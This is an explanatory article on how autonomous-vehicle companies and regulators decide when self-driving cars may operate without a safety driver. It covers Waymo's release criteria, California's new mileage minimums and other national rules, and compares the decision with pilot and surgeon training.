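| Cruise, San Francisco, 2020 | About 2 million in California | A permit for five cars on specified streets | Crash reports, without the driverless mileage IIHS needed |
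| Aurora, Dallas to Houston, 2025 | About 3 million | One route, 1,200 driverless miles by the announcement | A public account of its safety methods |
| Tesla, Austin, 2026 | About 800,000 by Robotaxi, and billions by customers | "A few" cars | Crash reports with descriptions blacked out; a safety report nine months later |

These totals don't show how many supervised miles are enough. Cruise and Aurora had each driven a few million, but Cruise's fault was too rare to appear in that distance, and Aurora's problem concerned the truck. Tesla's total could be 800,000 miles or several billion, depending on whether customers' supervised drives count as testing the taxi. The requirements also differed. Waymo recorded more than 13 million test miles in California before getting its commercial driverless permit there, while Tesla has logged 562 in the state since 2016 and chose to start in Texas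 (EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026)).

Waymo's cars also still had faults after long testing and years of carrying passengers without a safety driver. CBS News reports that in 2025 the company recalled more than 1,200 of them because the software had let them drive into chains, gates and similar barriers.

All four companies began small and differed more in how fast they expanded. Waymo took over two years to go from its public opening to a million driverless miles. Cruise went from one million to about five million in roughly eight months. In August 2023, it halved its active fleet at the DMV's request after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. Tesla reached its first million in a little over seven months, then drove another two million in about six weeks.

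A fleet that grows quickly encounters rare faults sooner, but more cars have the fault when it appears. At its late-October pace, Tesla's fleet would encounter a failure that occurs once every 10 million miles about every four and a half months. Waymo's early fleet would probably have taken years to encounter one, and far fewer passengers would have been at risk before engineers could correct it.

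## The criteria developers use to decide on release

Companies have released cars after very different amounts of supervised driving, so they must be deciding on something besides mileage. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with one testing expert at each of nine companies in six countries. The experts planned their tests around the function, the operating domain and the maturity of the system, and they used different criteria to decide when a stage of testing was complete. The researchers recruited seven of the nine experts through their own contacts, so the study can't show how common each practice is, but the companies range from large carmakers to a firm of at most ten people. The researchers found that companies still have no settled way to tell whether their evidence is comprehensive and convincing enough.

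### How a safety case works

A safety case sets out the reasons for release in a form that other people can check. For example, a company might use one to show that its car can cope with a computer failure.

- The claim is that the car stops safely whenever its main computer fails.
- The argument is that a second computer notices the failure and brakes, and that no single fault can disable both.
- The evidence is 300 test-track runs in which engineers switched off the main computer and the car stopped every time, plus a review of the wiring.

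By the zero-failure bound, 300 successes with no failures give 95% confidence that the second computer fails less than once in 100 attempts. Suppose a reviewer then notices that both computers draw their power through the same fuse. The argument no longer holds, even though every test result is still correct, because switching off one computer never tested the fuse. Another 3,000 runs of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, but writing down the argument allowed the reviewer to check it and find the flaw.

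The safety case for a whole car makes a broader top-level claim, usually that the car poses no unreasonable risk in its operating domain. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) supports this claim with two sets of criteria, one for the service as a whole, such as its overall crash rate, and one for particular situations, such as a child running out from behind a parked van. The company also has to argue that unforeseen situations are unlikely to violate either set of criteria.

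Engineers distinguish an acceptance criterion, which states how safe a self-driving car must be, from a validation target, which is the result that would show the car meets that criterion. If the criterion is that the car injures people less often than human drivers do, the target might be 3.9 million miles driven without an injury.

A company that has already decided to release its car can easily write a safety case that includes only the favourable evidence. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this danger in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* and offer the publication of Waymo's method as a partial remedy, but they did not publish the safety case itself.

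### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo's criteria concern residual risk, the risk that remains after all known safety measures are in place. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria, which fall roughly into four groups.

| What it tests | Criterion | What Waymo has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Design | System safety | Engineers have looked for hazards, from broken parts to foreseeable misuse, and dealt with those above the risk target |
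| Design | Cybersecurity | No known weakness leaves attackers a serious opening |
| Design | Verification and validation | The system passes the tests attached to its requirements, and any it doesn't pass leave an acceptable risk |
| Crashes | Collision avoidance | The car responds well enough when other people create a danger |
| Crashes | Predicted collisions | The expected crash rate, at each level of severity, compares well with human drivers' |
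| Crashes | Vulnerable road users | The car behaves acceptably near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| Crashes | High severity | Tests cover the foreseeable situations that could badly hurt someone |
| Everyday driving | Impeded progress | The car rarely stops in a bad place, crawls or gets stranded |
| Everyday driving | Rules of the road | The car obeys traffic law |
| Known faults | Conservative severity | Engineers have judged each bug by the worst harm it could plausibly do, and resolved it |
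| Known faults | Risk management | Staff track each risk above "very low" and resolve it on time |
| Known faults | Field safety | Staff can spot new dangers after release and suspend the service |

The evidence for the design group is mostly completed work: hazard analyses, security reviews and requirements with a passing test. It shows how thoroughly the company has looked for problems but doesn't measure how well the car drives. The paper gives no figure for the risk target or for how complete the work must be.

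The evidence on crashes comes from simulated scenarios, test drives and earlier driverless service. Waymo assesses collision avoidance by comparing the car with a model of an unimpaired driver watching the danger. It predicts collisions by combining real crashes with crashes from counterfactual simulations. Waymo has published the driver model and the human crash rates it uses for comparison, but not by how much the car must outperform either. One criterion ranks dangerous situations by frequency and gives the cut-off as ">X%".

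Waymo judges everyday driving by the rates of bad stops and broken traffic rules, with particular attention to stops near fast roads. For known faults, it counts unresolved problems and missed deadlines. The paper gives no target for any of these measures.

Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators must agree on which measures to use before they can set minimum benchmarks. That is a reasonable objection to setting one number for every company, since a crash rate considered safe in central San Francisco would be poor on empty suburban streets. But it isn't a reason for Waymo not to publish the targets it already uses for its own cars.

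### Who reviews a release, and who approves it

Each criterion has an owner, a specialist who proposes the target, runs the tests and writes a report on the proposed release. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff weighs the twelve reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which in 2020 consisted of executives from safety, engineering and product teams, makes the final decision. The Board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes them harder to lower after a disappointing result.

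Favarò and colleagues describe no vote, veto or other formal rule for settling disagreements. Owners present their findings in person, senior leaders can question the specialists directly, and the Board can change the committee's recommended targets, so disagreements presumably go up the hierarchy until someone decides. No criterion automatically outranks the others. One failing measure seldom makes the risk unreasonable, although a single event has blocked a release.

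Waymo can't yet add up risks as different as a hacked computer and a missed cyclist, so the final step has to be a judgement. But this flexibility makes it easier for a group that wants to proceed to explain away a bad result, because no single result has to be decisive.

The Board also decides how large the release will be. It can exclude driving in denser fog, send new software to a few cars first, cap the fleet's total mileage or allow more miles in one city than another. For example, using invented numbers, if the Board can't rule out a rate as high as one serious crash per 500,000 miles, capping the first stage at 50,000 miles would limit the expected number of serious crashes to 0.1 even at that rate.

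Waymo's 2020 paper, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, already described the same overall standard, along with a Safety Board and a policy of starting small. It explained the company's test methods and listed crashes, completed trips and obedience to traffic rules as the three main things to measure. The 2025 paper turns the methods into separate criteria, names the people responsible for each and explains how the Board limits a release. The evidence has changed more than the procedure, because Waymo had little driverless driving to learn from in 2020 and can now check a new release against the record of earlier ones. Neither paper gives the thresholds a release must meet.

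### How San Diego went driverless

California's DMV approved driverless service in San Diego on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the state's utilities commission. Waymo says that its technology transfers well to new areas, but that it still completes its own validation before going driverless in any of them.

In a new city, Waymo compares the car's driving with a proven baseline, looks for local differences and adjusts the software where necessary. Recordings of supervised drives, with a specialist aboard, contribute to its estimates of crashes, bad stops and broken traffic rules. They can also reveal a dangerous situation or a bug that nobody had listed. They are of little use for the cybersecurity review, or for testing emergencies that are too rare or dangerous to wait for on the road.

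The rest of the evidence comes from driverless operation in cities where the system was released earlier, emergencies staged on test tracks, and simulation. By 2020 Waymo was simulating millions of driverless miles a day, covering in a few days as much distance as its cars drove around Phoenix in all of 2019. None of the twelve criteria sets a minimum number of supervised miles.

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in San Diego, Denver and Tampa in the second half of 2026, after a period of employee-only rides. Driving in San Diego couldn't show whether the software was ready for Denver's winter, so Waymo prepared it with runs in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York, as Quartz reports. The supervised miles that are useful for a city may therefore be driven in another state.

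A new software version goes through the same review, but the cars don't have to explore a new city first. Engineers can run the new version on recordings of past drives and look for situations where it does worse than the old one. This is much faster than driving, but the results are less credible, so Waymo also tests the new version on real roads. Waymo then releases it to the fleet in stages, while staff check whether it behaves as predicted.

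### Four meanings of "safe enough"

"No unreasonable risk" is the usual standard in American regulation and the one Waymo applies. Engineers define unreasonable risk as risk that people judge unacceptable in a given context "according to valid societal moral concepts". The standard allows some risk but doesn't specify how much.

In 2017, a German government ethics commission proposed a more measurable standard: governments should license automated cars only if the cars are expected to do less harm than human drivers. Engineers call this a positive risk balance. Whether a car meets this standard depends heavily on which drivers and roads are used for comparison. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as its safest.

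A third standard requires a new system to be at least as good as existing ones. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) give its French name, *globalement au moins aussi bon*, in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*. The standard gets stricter as technology improves, since a city's second driverless service may have to match the first, which had only human drivers to match.

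The fourth standard is a careful and competent driver, which rules out comparison with people who are drunk or texting. It overlaps with the first because European Union and United Nations rules define unreasonable risk as more risk than a carefully and competently driven car poses (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025, *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*). Careful and competent driving is difficult to quantify. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe one attempt, in which expert assessors rated people's driving, but it has so far covered only the distance drivers keep from the car ahead on a highway.

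Suppose average drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, careful and competent drivers have two, and an established driverless service has one. System A has three and no identifiable fault. System B has only 0.8 but sometimes drives past stopped school buses. (All these figures are invented.)

| Standard | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer harms than average drivers | Pass | Pass |
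| As good as a careful and competent driver, on overall risk | Fail | Pass |
| At least as good as the established service | Fail | Pass |
| No unreasonable risk, as safety recalls apply it | Pass | Fail |

The last row follows Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years. He argues in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that regulators recall cars for specific defects, so a car with a high crash rate and no identifiable cause can stay on the road. He imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. There might be no defect to recall, yet the roads could be more dangerous than they are now. Waymo's version of the standard is broader because it includes a comparison with human crash rates, but nobody outside the company can tell whether System A would pass.

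A self-driving car can be safer than the average car but less safe than it would be with a person driving. Koopman and Widen describe a car whose automatic emergency braking prevents many crashes, but whose self-driving software cancels some of that benefit by causing others. It may still beat the average car, which is older and lacks the braking system. They cite an analysis of a driver assistance feature in which the adjusted crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on than off. Comparing the same model of car under human and automated control would show whether the software makes it less safe.

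Koopman would set several minimum requirements and insist that a car meet all of them. It must do no more harm than human drivers, drive defensively, obey traffic rules, have no unresolved safety defects and not shift danger onto pedestrians or any other group. System B would have to wait until its makers fixed the school-bus problem, however good its average. This is stricter than Waymo's overall judgement, in which no criterion is automatically decisive. It also leaves less room for discretion, though someone still has to choose the minimums.

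### The argument for releasing cars early

Waiting also carries a risk, because people go on dying in crashes that better cars might prevent. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises a study in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to measure that risk. They argue that self-driving cars improve by driving, so a larger fleet would save lives immediately and become safer sooner.

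In one scenario, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulation delays the cars until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and they save 580,000 lives. Across 500 possible futures, early release saved more lives than late release in the long run in every case, and in the short run in most.

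The size of the benefit depends on how long perfection takes. If companies could reach it through simulation and supervised driving in five years instead of twenty, far fewer people would die because of the wait. The model also assumes that people can tell when a car has become 10% safer, and RAND acknowledges that there is no accepted way to do this. Showing a 10% reduction in deaths with 80% power would take about 51 billion miles, by the formula for detecting small improvements. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would need more than 2,300 years to drive that far.

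Koopman and Widen's first objection is that deaths are hard to measure at launch. They add that one bad update or a citywide power cut could affect hundreds of cars at once, whereas ordinary crash statistics assume that drivers fail independently.

They also ask who bears the risk. If the first self-driving cars are more dangerous than human drivers, people on the road today face more danger so that later road users can be safer. Those hurt may be pedestrians who never chose to ride in one. Koopman and Widen write that "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide," so a good average doesn't excuse reckless driving in a particular case.

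A gradual release partly answers the objection about uncertainty. Suppose a company believes its cars are 10% safer than human drivers, but they are really 50% more dangerous. If they do 0.1% of American driving, they will cause about 55 deaths a year where human drivers would have caused 37. Investigators would probably notice a difference that large within the year, after about 18 additional deaths. At 10% of American driving, the same mistake would cause about 1,850 additional deaths a year. But starting small doesn't compensate the first 18 people or obtain their consent.

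The two sides are closer than they seem. Kalra says the right point for release is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry. Koopman agrees that a car shouldn't have to be perfect once it meets all the minimums. They differ mainly over whether a lower average death rate is a sufficient reason to release a car. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes shows that a company can release cars before they are perfect and do well, but it doesn't settle this disagreement, because it is much better than the 10% improvement in RAND's scenario and followed years of supervised testing.

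Kalra also had a family connection to the industry, since her husband was a co-founder and president of Nuro. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his companies influenced the study.

### When the company judges its own car

Koopman (2023) told Congress that companies have significant incentives to cut corners on safety. They also have reasons not to, as the end of Cruise's robotaxi business showed. But fear of a disaster restrains a company less when it is running out of money or expects a rival to launch first.

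Waymo tries to limit the conflict of interest by keeping the team that writes the safety case separate from the people who run the tests, and by having another internal reviewer look for bias. These precautions are useful, especially against honest mistakes, but all of these people still work for Waymo. Outsiders can't check whether a release met its targets without knowing what the targets were.

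The German testing company TÜV SÜD has carried out the main outside audits. Waymo (2024) announced a review of how it works with police, fire and ambulance crews. Waymo (2025) reported the next audits, which covered its remote assistance and its safety case programme. Over several months, the auditors read policies, interviewed staff and spent several days watching the remote assistance operation. They found that Waymo followed the relevant industry guidance and, for safety cases, an international standard.

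The audits make it more likely that Waymo follows the procedures it describes. The auditors checked how the company builds and manages its safety case. Waymo's announcement doesn't report any finding that its targets were strict enough or that a particular software version was safe. Some of the guidance they used came from an industry consortium, and Waymo says it spent years helping to shape the industry's best practices, so the auditors were partly measuring the company against guidance it had influenced.

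In a slide presentation, Koopman (2023) called the question of who decides on release, and on what basis, the leading ethical issue for self-driving cars. One of his proposals is that companies publish a safety prediction before they deploy. Waymo already predicts the crash rate for each release and compares it with what happens afterwards. If Waymo published the prediction in advance, outsiders could make the same comparison without Waymo having to reveal how its software works.

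## What regulators require before a car may drive itself

In California, a company needs the DMV's approval before its car may drive without a safety driver. Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, the company must have a minimum amount of supervised experience before it can apply, as a teenager must. Most other governments set no minimum.

### California's minimum mileage

In California, a company needs one permit to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to use the cars outside a testing programme (deployment). The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the mileage required for driverless testing, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets it for deployment.

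| Vehicle | Miles with a safety driver, before driverless testing | Driverless miles, before deployment | Miles before a major change to a permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car or other light vehicle | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Low-speed vehicle, with a top speed of 20 to 25 mph | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Truck of 10,001 pounds or more | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

A company counts the miles driven by its whole fleet, so a large fleet can reach the minimum quickly. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour, would cover 50,000 miles in 20 hours.

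Makers of Level 3 systems, which still need a person in the driver's seat, skip the driverless stage and can apply for deployment after 50,000 miles with a safety driver. A company that wants to charge robotaxi passengers must also meet the state utilities commission's separate requirements, which the new rules don't change, according to Inside Global Tech.

Makers of light vehicles must drive all of these miles in California. Truck companies may drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles at each stage in other states, so at least 200,000 of their million miles must be in California. They must report crashes, system failures and hard braking from the out-of-state driving, which must take place in conditions that are the same as California's or "comparable". The California DMV says this means similar in road type, speed, climate and road markings, among other things. Miles on a flat Texas interstate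 should therefore count towards driving on a flat Californian one, but it is less clear that they should count towards driving on a snowy mountain pass.

The miles must also cover the whole operating domain, but the rules set no minimum for driving in rain, at night or on any particular kind of road. If it rains during one mile in 20, a car could qualify with 2,500 miles in the rain. Teenagers, by contrast, must complete a minimum amount of night driving.

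### Where the figures came from

The California DMV based the 50,000-mile minimum on testing data from companies that already had driverless testing permits, according to its *Initial Statement of Reasons*, which explains the original proposal. It did not calculate how many miles would make a car safe. The truck figure is based on the mileage of truck fleets in other states and reflects their longer routes and higher speeds. Low-speed vehicles have a lower minimum because they use a more limited set of routes.

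Basing the minimum on the mileage of past applicants is a sensible way to turn away companies with hardly any experience, but some past applicants may have needed to drive further. Cruise drove 2 million miles in California before getting its driverless permit, forty times the new minimum, without discovering the fault behind its 2023 crash.

The DMV says it will judge each application on all the evidence rather than treat the minimum mileage as proof of safety. It sets lower figures for changing a permit because it assumes the company has already been through a full review. It gives light vehicles no credit for miles driven in other states because it considers places such as San Francisco too complex, though a company can submit those miles as extra evidence.

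The department took three rounds of public comments between April 2025 and February 2026. The mileage figures stayed the same, but companies won several changes to what they must submit:

- They must describe their safety case and how the evidence supports it, but need not hand over all the evidence.
- They no longer have to send in a revised safety case within ten business days of a material change.
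- They must list hard-braking events when they apply, but need not explain the cause of each.
- Truck companies don't have to list every route they will use.

Companies had objected that the original requirements would be burdensome, and the DMV accepted that the evidence behind a safety case can be highly technical and very long. But a description could easily leave out a detail that undermines the safety case, such as two computers sharing a fuse. The DMV can request more information and bring in outside experts, so the quality of the review will depend on how often it does.

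### What 50,000 miles can show

If a company's cars drive 50,000 miles without a crash, their true crash rate could still be as high as 60 per million miles at 95% confidence, about 15 times the human rate of 4.06 in IIHS's study. The company would need about 740,000 crash-free miles to show with the same confidence that its cars crash less often than people do.

It would not be unusual for even a bad driver to go 50,000 miles without a crash. An average human driver would have an 82% chance of doing so, and a driver who crashed five times as often would have a 36% chance.

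The record from the supervised stage is even weaker evidence because safety drivers correct some of the car's errors. If they catch nine dangerous errors out of ten, a clean 50,000 miles is compatible with up to 600 such errors per million miles. The driverless stage removes this problem, which is a good reason to set a separate minimum for it. But 50,000 driverless miles are still too few to measure a crash rate well.

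These calculations are for a car with no crashes, but the rules don't require a crash-free record. A company must report its crashes from the previous year, but no number of crashes automatically disqualifies it. A company with several crashes in 50,000 miles would still meet the mileage requirement, and the DMV would have to decide whether to refuse the permit because of them.

The mileage is more useful for finding common faults. The table gives the chance that a fault will appear at least once, assuming the fault occurs at random and the test miles are typical of later driving.

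| How often the fault occurs | 25,000 miles | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 miles | 92% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| Once in 100,000 miles | 22% | 39% | 99% |
| Once in a million miles | 2% | 5% | 39% |
| Once in 10 million miles | 0.2% | 0.5% | 5% |

If a car regularly misjudges left turns, its company should therefore discover the problem well before it can apply for driverless testing. Cruise estimated that a crash like the one in San Francisco, with a risk of serious injury, would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so a company would probably complete even the truck minimum without one. The thresholds screen out companies that have driven too little to find their cars' common faults, but they don't prove that a car is safe.

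Raising the minimum for cars to 740,000 miles would allow a proper comparison of crash rates if the cars had no crashes. It would also make entry harder for small companies and still provide almost no evidence about deaths. The better argument for a higher minimum is that it would expose more faults before the safety driver leaves.

### What the DMV judges besides mileage

The DMV must be satisfied that the car does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of causing or worsening an injury before it grants a deployment permit. The rules don't define unreasonable risk, so the department has a lot of discretion. It can refuse a company that has driven millions of miles, but a company can't know in advance what crash rate would be acceptable.

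The company must certify that its own tests show the cars are safe, and sign its plans and reports under penalty of perjury. It must also submit its safety case and recent records.

A company that already has a permit must apply again before it operates on new roads, in new areas or at new hours, or raises its top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. It must also reapply before it changes the level of automation, adds a new make or model of vehicle, or removes a restriction, such as a ban on driving in heavy rain.

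The extra miles must be driven with a safety driver for a driverless testing permit, but can be driven with or without one for a deployment permit. Smaller increases in speed need no new approval, although going from 40 to 55 miles an hour nearly doubles the energy of a crash.

Software updates don't need this approval. Companies must name the software version in their testing applications, which the California DMV says will help it track risks, but a new version does not require more test miles. Companies with deployment permits must also update their software when safety requires it, and making every urgent fix wait for a new permit would keep cars with known faults on the road. Still, an update can change how a car drives far more than an extra hour of evening service can, and the extra hour does need approval. If each major update required 25,000 supervised miles, RAND's 100 cars would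 complete them in ten hours. This test would catch some of the worst mistakes, though it would not show that the update was safe.

Even after a company has deployed its cars, the DMV can suspend its permit immediately if it misrepresents safety information, which was one of the department's complaints about Cruise. The DMV can also do this for vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving system. These powers partly make up for low requirements for getting a permit, if the department learns about problems quickly.

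### The Teamsters' lawsuit over trucks

Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that California had barred self-driving trucks of 10,001 pounds or more while the industry grew in states such as Texas. New rules ended the ban, and in August 2026 Teamsters California, a union group representing about 250,000 workers, sued to overturn them.

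The legal claim concerns how the DMV made the rules. State agencies must prepare a detailed economic assessment of any rule whose costs or benefits will exceed $50 million in a year. The DMV estimated the cost at $5.8 million and did not prepare an assessment. Riquelmy reports in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* that the union estimates direct costs of almost $288 million in the first year, and almost $576 million with indirect costs. The union's figures include what companies would spend on trucks, buildings, test drivers and technicians when they enter the state.

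The union's public case is about jobs and safety. In its complaint, the union says self-driving trucks could eventually eliminate more than 200,000 drivers' jobs. In the Los Angeles Times' *California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters' lawsuit says* (2026), its co-chair, Peter Finn, pointed to Waymo cars that stalled during a blackout in San Francisco and warned of the danger from much heavier vehicles at highway speeds. A fault that leaves a taxi blocking a city street could be much more dangerous in a truck on a freeway, but city taxis are weak evidence of how often trucks built by other companies would fail.

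William Riggs, who directs a programme on self-driving vehicles at the University of San Francisco, rejected the charge that the state had rushed, telling the newspaper that the DMV had spent more than a year on proposals, hearings and revisions. That answers the complaint about speed, but even a long process could have omitted an assessment that the law required.

The court case could affect cars as well as trucks, because the union wants the judge to set aside the amended regulations, and the same package introduced the mileage minimums for light vehicles. The case will not settle whether 500,000 miles, the Californian minimum for driverless truck deliveries, is enough. Aurora had driven about 3 million supervised miles, six times that minimum, before its first driverless deliveries in Texas. The suit was still pending in late August, when the DMV declined to comment on it. *Teamsters sue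 California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes it as a potential challenge for the state's next governor, who will have to balance the concerns of labour against those of the technology industry.

### Laws without a mileage figure

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for how safe self-driving cars must be but does not specify how much test driving a company must do to meet it. The government must write safety principles that aim for these cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". To be authorised, a car must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives.

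This standard is higher than that of the average driver, and it would take more evidence to show from driving data alone that a car meets it. If careful and competent drivers crashed half as often as the average in IIHS's study, a company would need about 1.5 million crash-free miles to show that its cars crashed less often than those drivers. The Act became law in May 2024, but the authorisation scheme depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, with small driverless passenger services possible from spring 2026.

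United Nations rules, which many countries apply when they approve new vehicles, specify what a car must be able to do. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour, and later amendments raised the limit to 130. One requirement concerns another car cutting in ahead. If the other car has been visibly moving across for long enough, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

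v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the speed, in metres per second, at which the car is closing on the one in front. The formula allows the system 0.35 seconds to respond and assumes that it then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 metres.

An examiner can test how a car handles dangerous cut-ins on a track in an afternoon, whereas waiting for enough of them on public roads could take months. But a car can pass every specified test and still fail in a situation that nobody thought to specify. The regulation therefore also requires an audit of the company's safety work and a test on public roads. The UN scheduled a vote for June 2026 on broader rules covering driverless systems in general.

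The European Union adopted rules for approving fully driverless vehicles in 2022. The manufacturer must choose and justify its own safety target, and the authorities check its evidence and run tests. The regulation suggests, as an example, no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. By RAND's figures, American drivers cause nearly three deaths in that many hours, assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour.

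Nobody could demonstrate the EU's suggested rate with test driving before release, because the zero-failure bound would require 30 million hours without a death. California's 50,000 miles take only 2,000 hours at 25 miles per hour. Companies have to rely mainly on simulation, hazard analysis and component tests, so approval depends on how well the authorities can judge such evidence. The 2022 rules also limited approval to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans to allow unlimited production for more kinds of system.

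Some American states demand much less. Florida lets a company operate driverless cars without a special state permit if the cars meet requirements such as being insured and able to stop safely after a failure. Texas had a similar system until a 2025 law required state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles. To get it, a company mainly has to certify that its vehicles meet the legal requirements, and the law sets no minimum mileage. Tesla and Aurora began their driverless services in Texas.

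A state that regulates lightly relies on companies' caution, lawsuits after a crash and federal regulators. Federal regulators don't license self-driving cars before they go on the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment, and NHTSA can investigate defects and require recalls. NHTSA also collects crash reports from companies. California has written the June 2025 version of the federal reporting order into its own rules, so companies there will have to keep reporting even if NHTSA withdraws it.

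Cars without steering wheels or pedals may need a federal exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that a House subcommittee considered in early 2026, would raise that limit to 90,000 and require companies to prepare safety cases. Like European rules, the bill would rely on a safety argument rather than a minimum number of supervised miles.

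### What the rules borrow from the human licence

California's rules for machines resemble its rules for teenagers in several ways, but leave out the driving test.

| | Teenage driver | Light driverless vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised practice | 50 hours, ten at night | 50,000 miles across the fleet, with no minimum at night |
| Who vouches for it | A parent | The company |
| State's check | Written, vision and driving tests | Review of the safety case and records |
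| Early limits | No late-night driving and few young passengers | Approved conditions only, and no paying passengers during testing |
| How the limits end | Automatically, after a year | New application, with more miles |
| After a traffic offence | A ticket for the driver | A notice of noncompliance for the company |

Driving 50,000 miles at 20 miles an hour takes 2,500 hours, which is 50 times a teenager's 50-hour minimum. Neither the 50,000 miles nor the 50 hours is based on evidence about how much practice is enough.

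The ordinary driving test may not suit machines, because it relies on human knowledge that a machine may lack and a company could prepare its software for the route. But the UN and EU rules show that officials can test machines in other ways. An examiner could have another vehicle cut in suddenly on a closed track, or put a dummy under a stopped car to see whether the car stays still, without telling the company which tests to expect.

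California's application requirements include no such examination. Adding one would let the state observe directly how the car responds to some rare dangers that probably wouldn't occur in 50,000 supervised miles. Those miles would still be needed, because a few staged tests can't show how a car handles thousands of ordinary junctions.

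## How the same decision is made in flying, surgery, prescribing and office software

Supervised miles are weak evidence about a driver because crashes are rare and can't be undone. By contrast, a trainee surgeon fails often enough for a supervisor to count the failures, and a programmer can usually reverse a software agent's mistake. Airline flying is the most like driving, since its accidents are even rarer and American law also sets a fixed amount of experience.

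### Flying: 1,500 hours or demonstrated skill

In February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. Congress responded by raising the flying experience required of first officers, the pilots who sit beside an airline captain. Since 2013 the minimum has been 1,500 hours, up from 250. It is 1,000 for pilots with a four-year aviation degree from an approved college and 750 for those with military training.

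The rule would not have barred either Colgan pilot, since the captain had 3,379 hours and the first officer 2,244. The NTSB found that the captain pulled the nose up when the stall warning went off, the opposite of the correct response. He had also failed several flight tests. Many American pilots build up their hours by teaching beginners in small propeller planes, which gives them little practice flying jets, working with a crew or recovering an airliner from a stall.

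Competency-based training ends when the trainee has shown the required skills. The multi-crew pilot licence is a version of this for airline pilots. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, introduced it in 2006, but the United States has not adopted it. The licence requires only 240 hours of flight training, many of them in a simulator. Instructors assess the trainee on skills such as handling an engine failure and working with the other pilot. The graduate then flies passengers beside a training captain before joining the normal roster.

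The most direct evidence on whether flight hours predict performance comes from the Pilot Source Study, a series of studies by researchers at American universities that train pilots. Its 2010 round followed 2,156 first officers whom regional airlines had hired before the rule. The new pilots who did best in airline training had 500 to 1,000 hours, and graduates of accredited flight programmes also did well. In a later round, pilots hired after the rule had more hours but needed extra training more often.

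Flight hours may still matter despite these results. Airlines presumably hire pilots with 600 hours because they have some other strength, so a comparison among hired pilots understates how much pilots learn from flying. After 2013, airlines were also short of applicants and may have hired people they would once have rejected. The universities had an interest in finding that their graduates do well, and the outcome measured was success in training, not accidents. Among private pilots, William Knecht of the Federal Aviation Administration estimated in 2013 that accident risk may stay high well past 2,000 hours. Pilots probably keep improving with experience, but this evidence doesn't show that 1,500 hours is the point where they become safe.

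The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest American pilots' union, credits the rule with the steep fall in airline deaths after 2009. Regulators also introduced longer rest periods and better stall training in those years, so we can't attribute the fall to the required hours alone. European airlines hire first officers with a few hundred hours and have also had very few fatal crashes.

Tests can count for more in flying than in driving because an examiner can put a pilot through an engine fire or a stall in an approved simulator. Airlines also repeat the tests throughout a pilot's career. Clearing a new first officer to fly for an airline is a smaller step than letting a teenager drive alone, because the first officer sits beside a captain who can take over.

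### Surgery: independence one task at a time

Surgical training has no equivalent of the teenager's licence day until the very end. Instead, supervisors make entrustment decisions, each of which grants a trainee more independence in one particular task. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed the idea in 2005. The usual scale has five levels:

1. The trainee watches.
2. The trainee does the task with a supervisor in the room.
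3. The trainee does it with a supervisor nearby, who can come quickly.
4. The trainee does it without supervision.
5. The trainee supervises others.

A trainee can be at level 4 for removing an appendix and level 2 for removing part of the bowel. The American Board of Surgery introduced this system in 2023 for 18 common activities in general surgery. It also kept its minimum of 850 operations, so American surgeons, like Californian teenagers learning to drive, must both complete a set amount of practice and satisfy an assessor.

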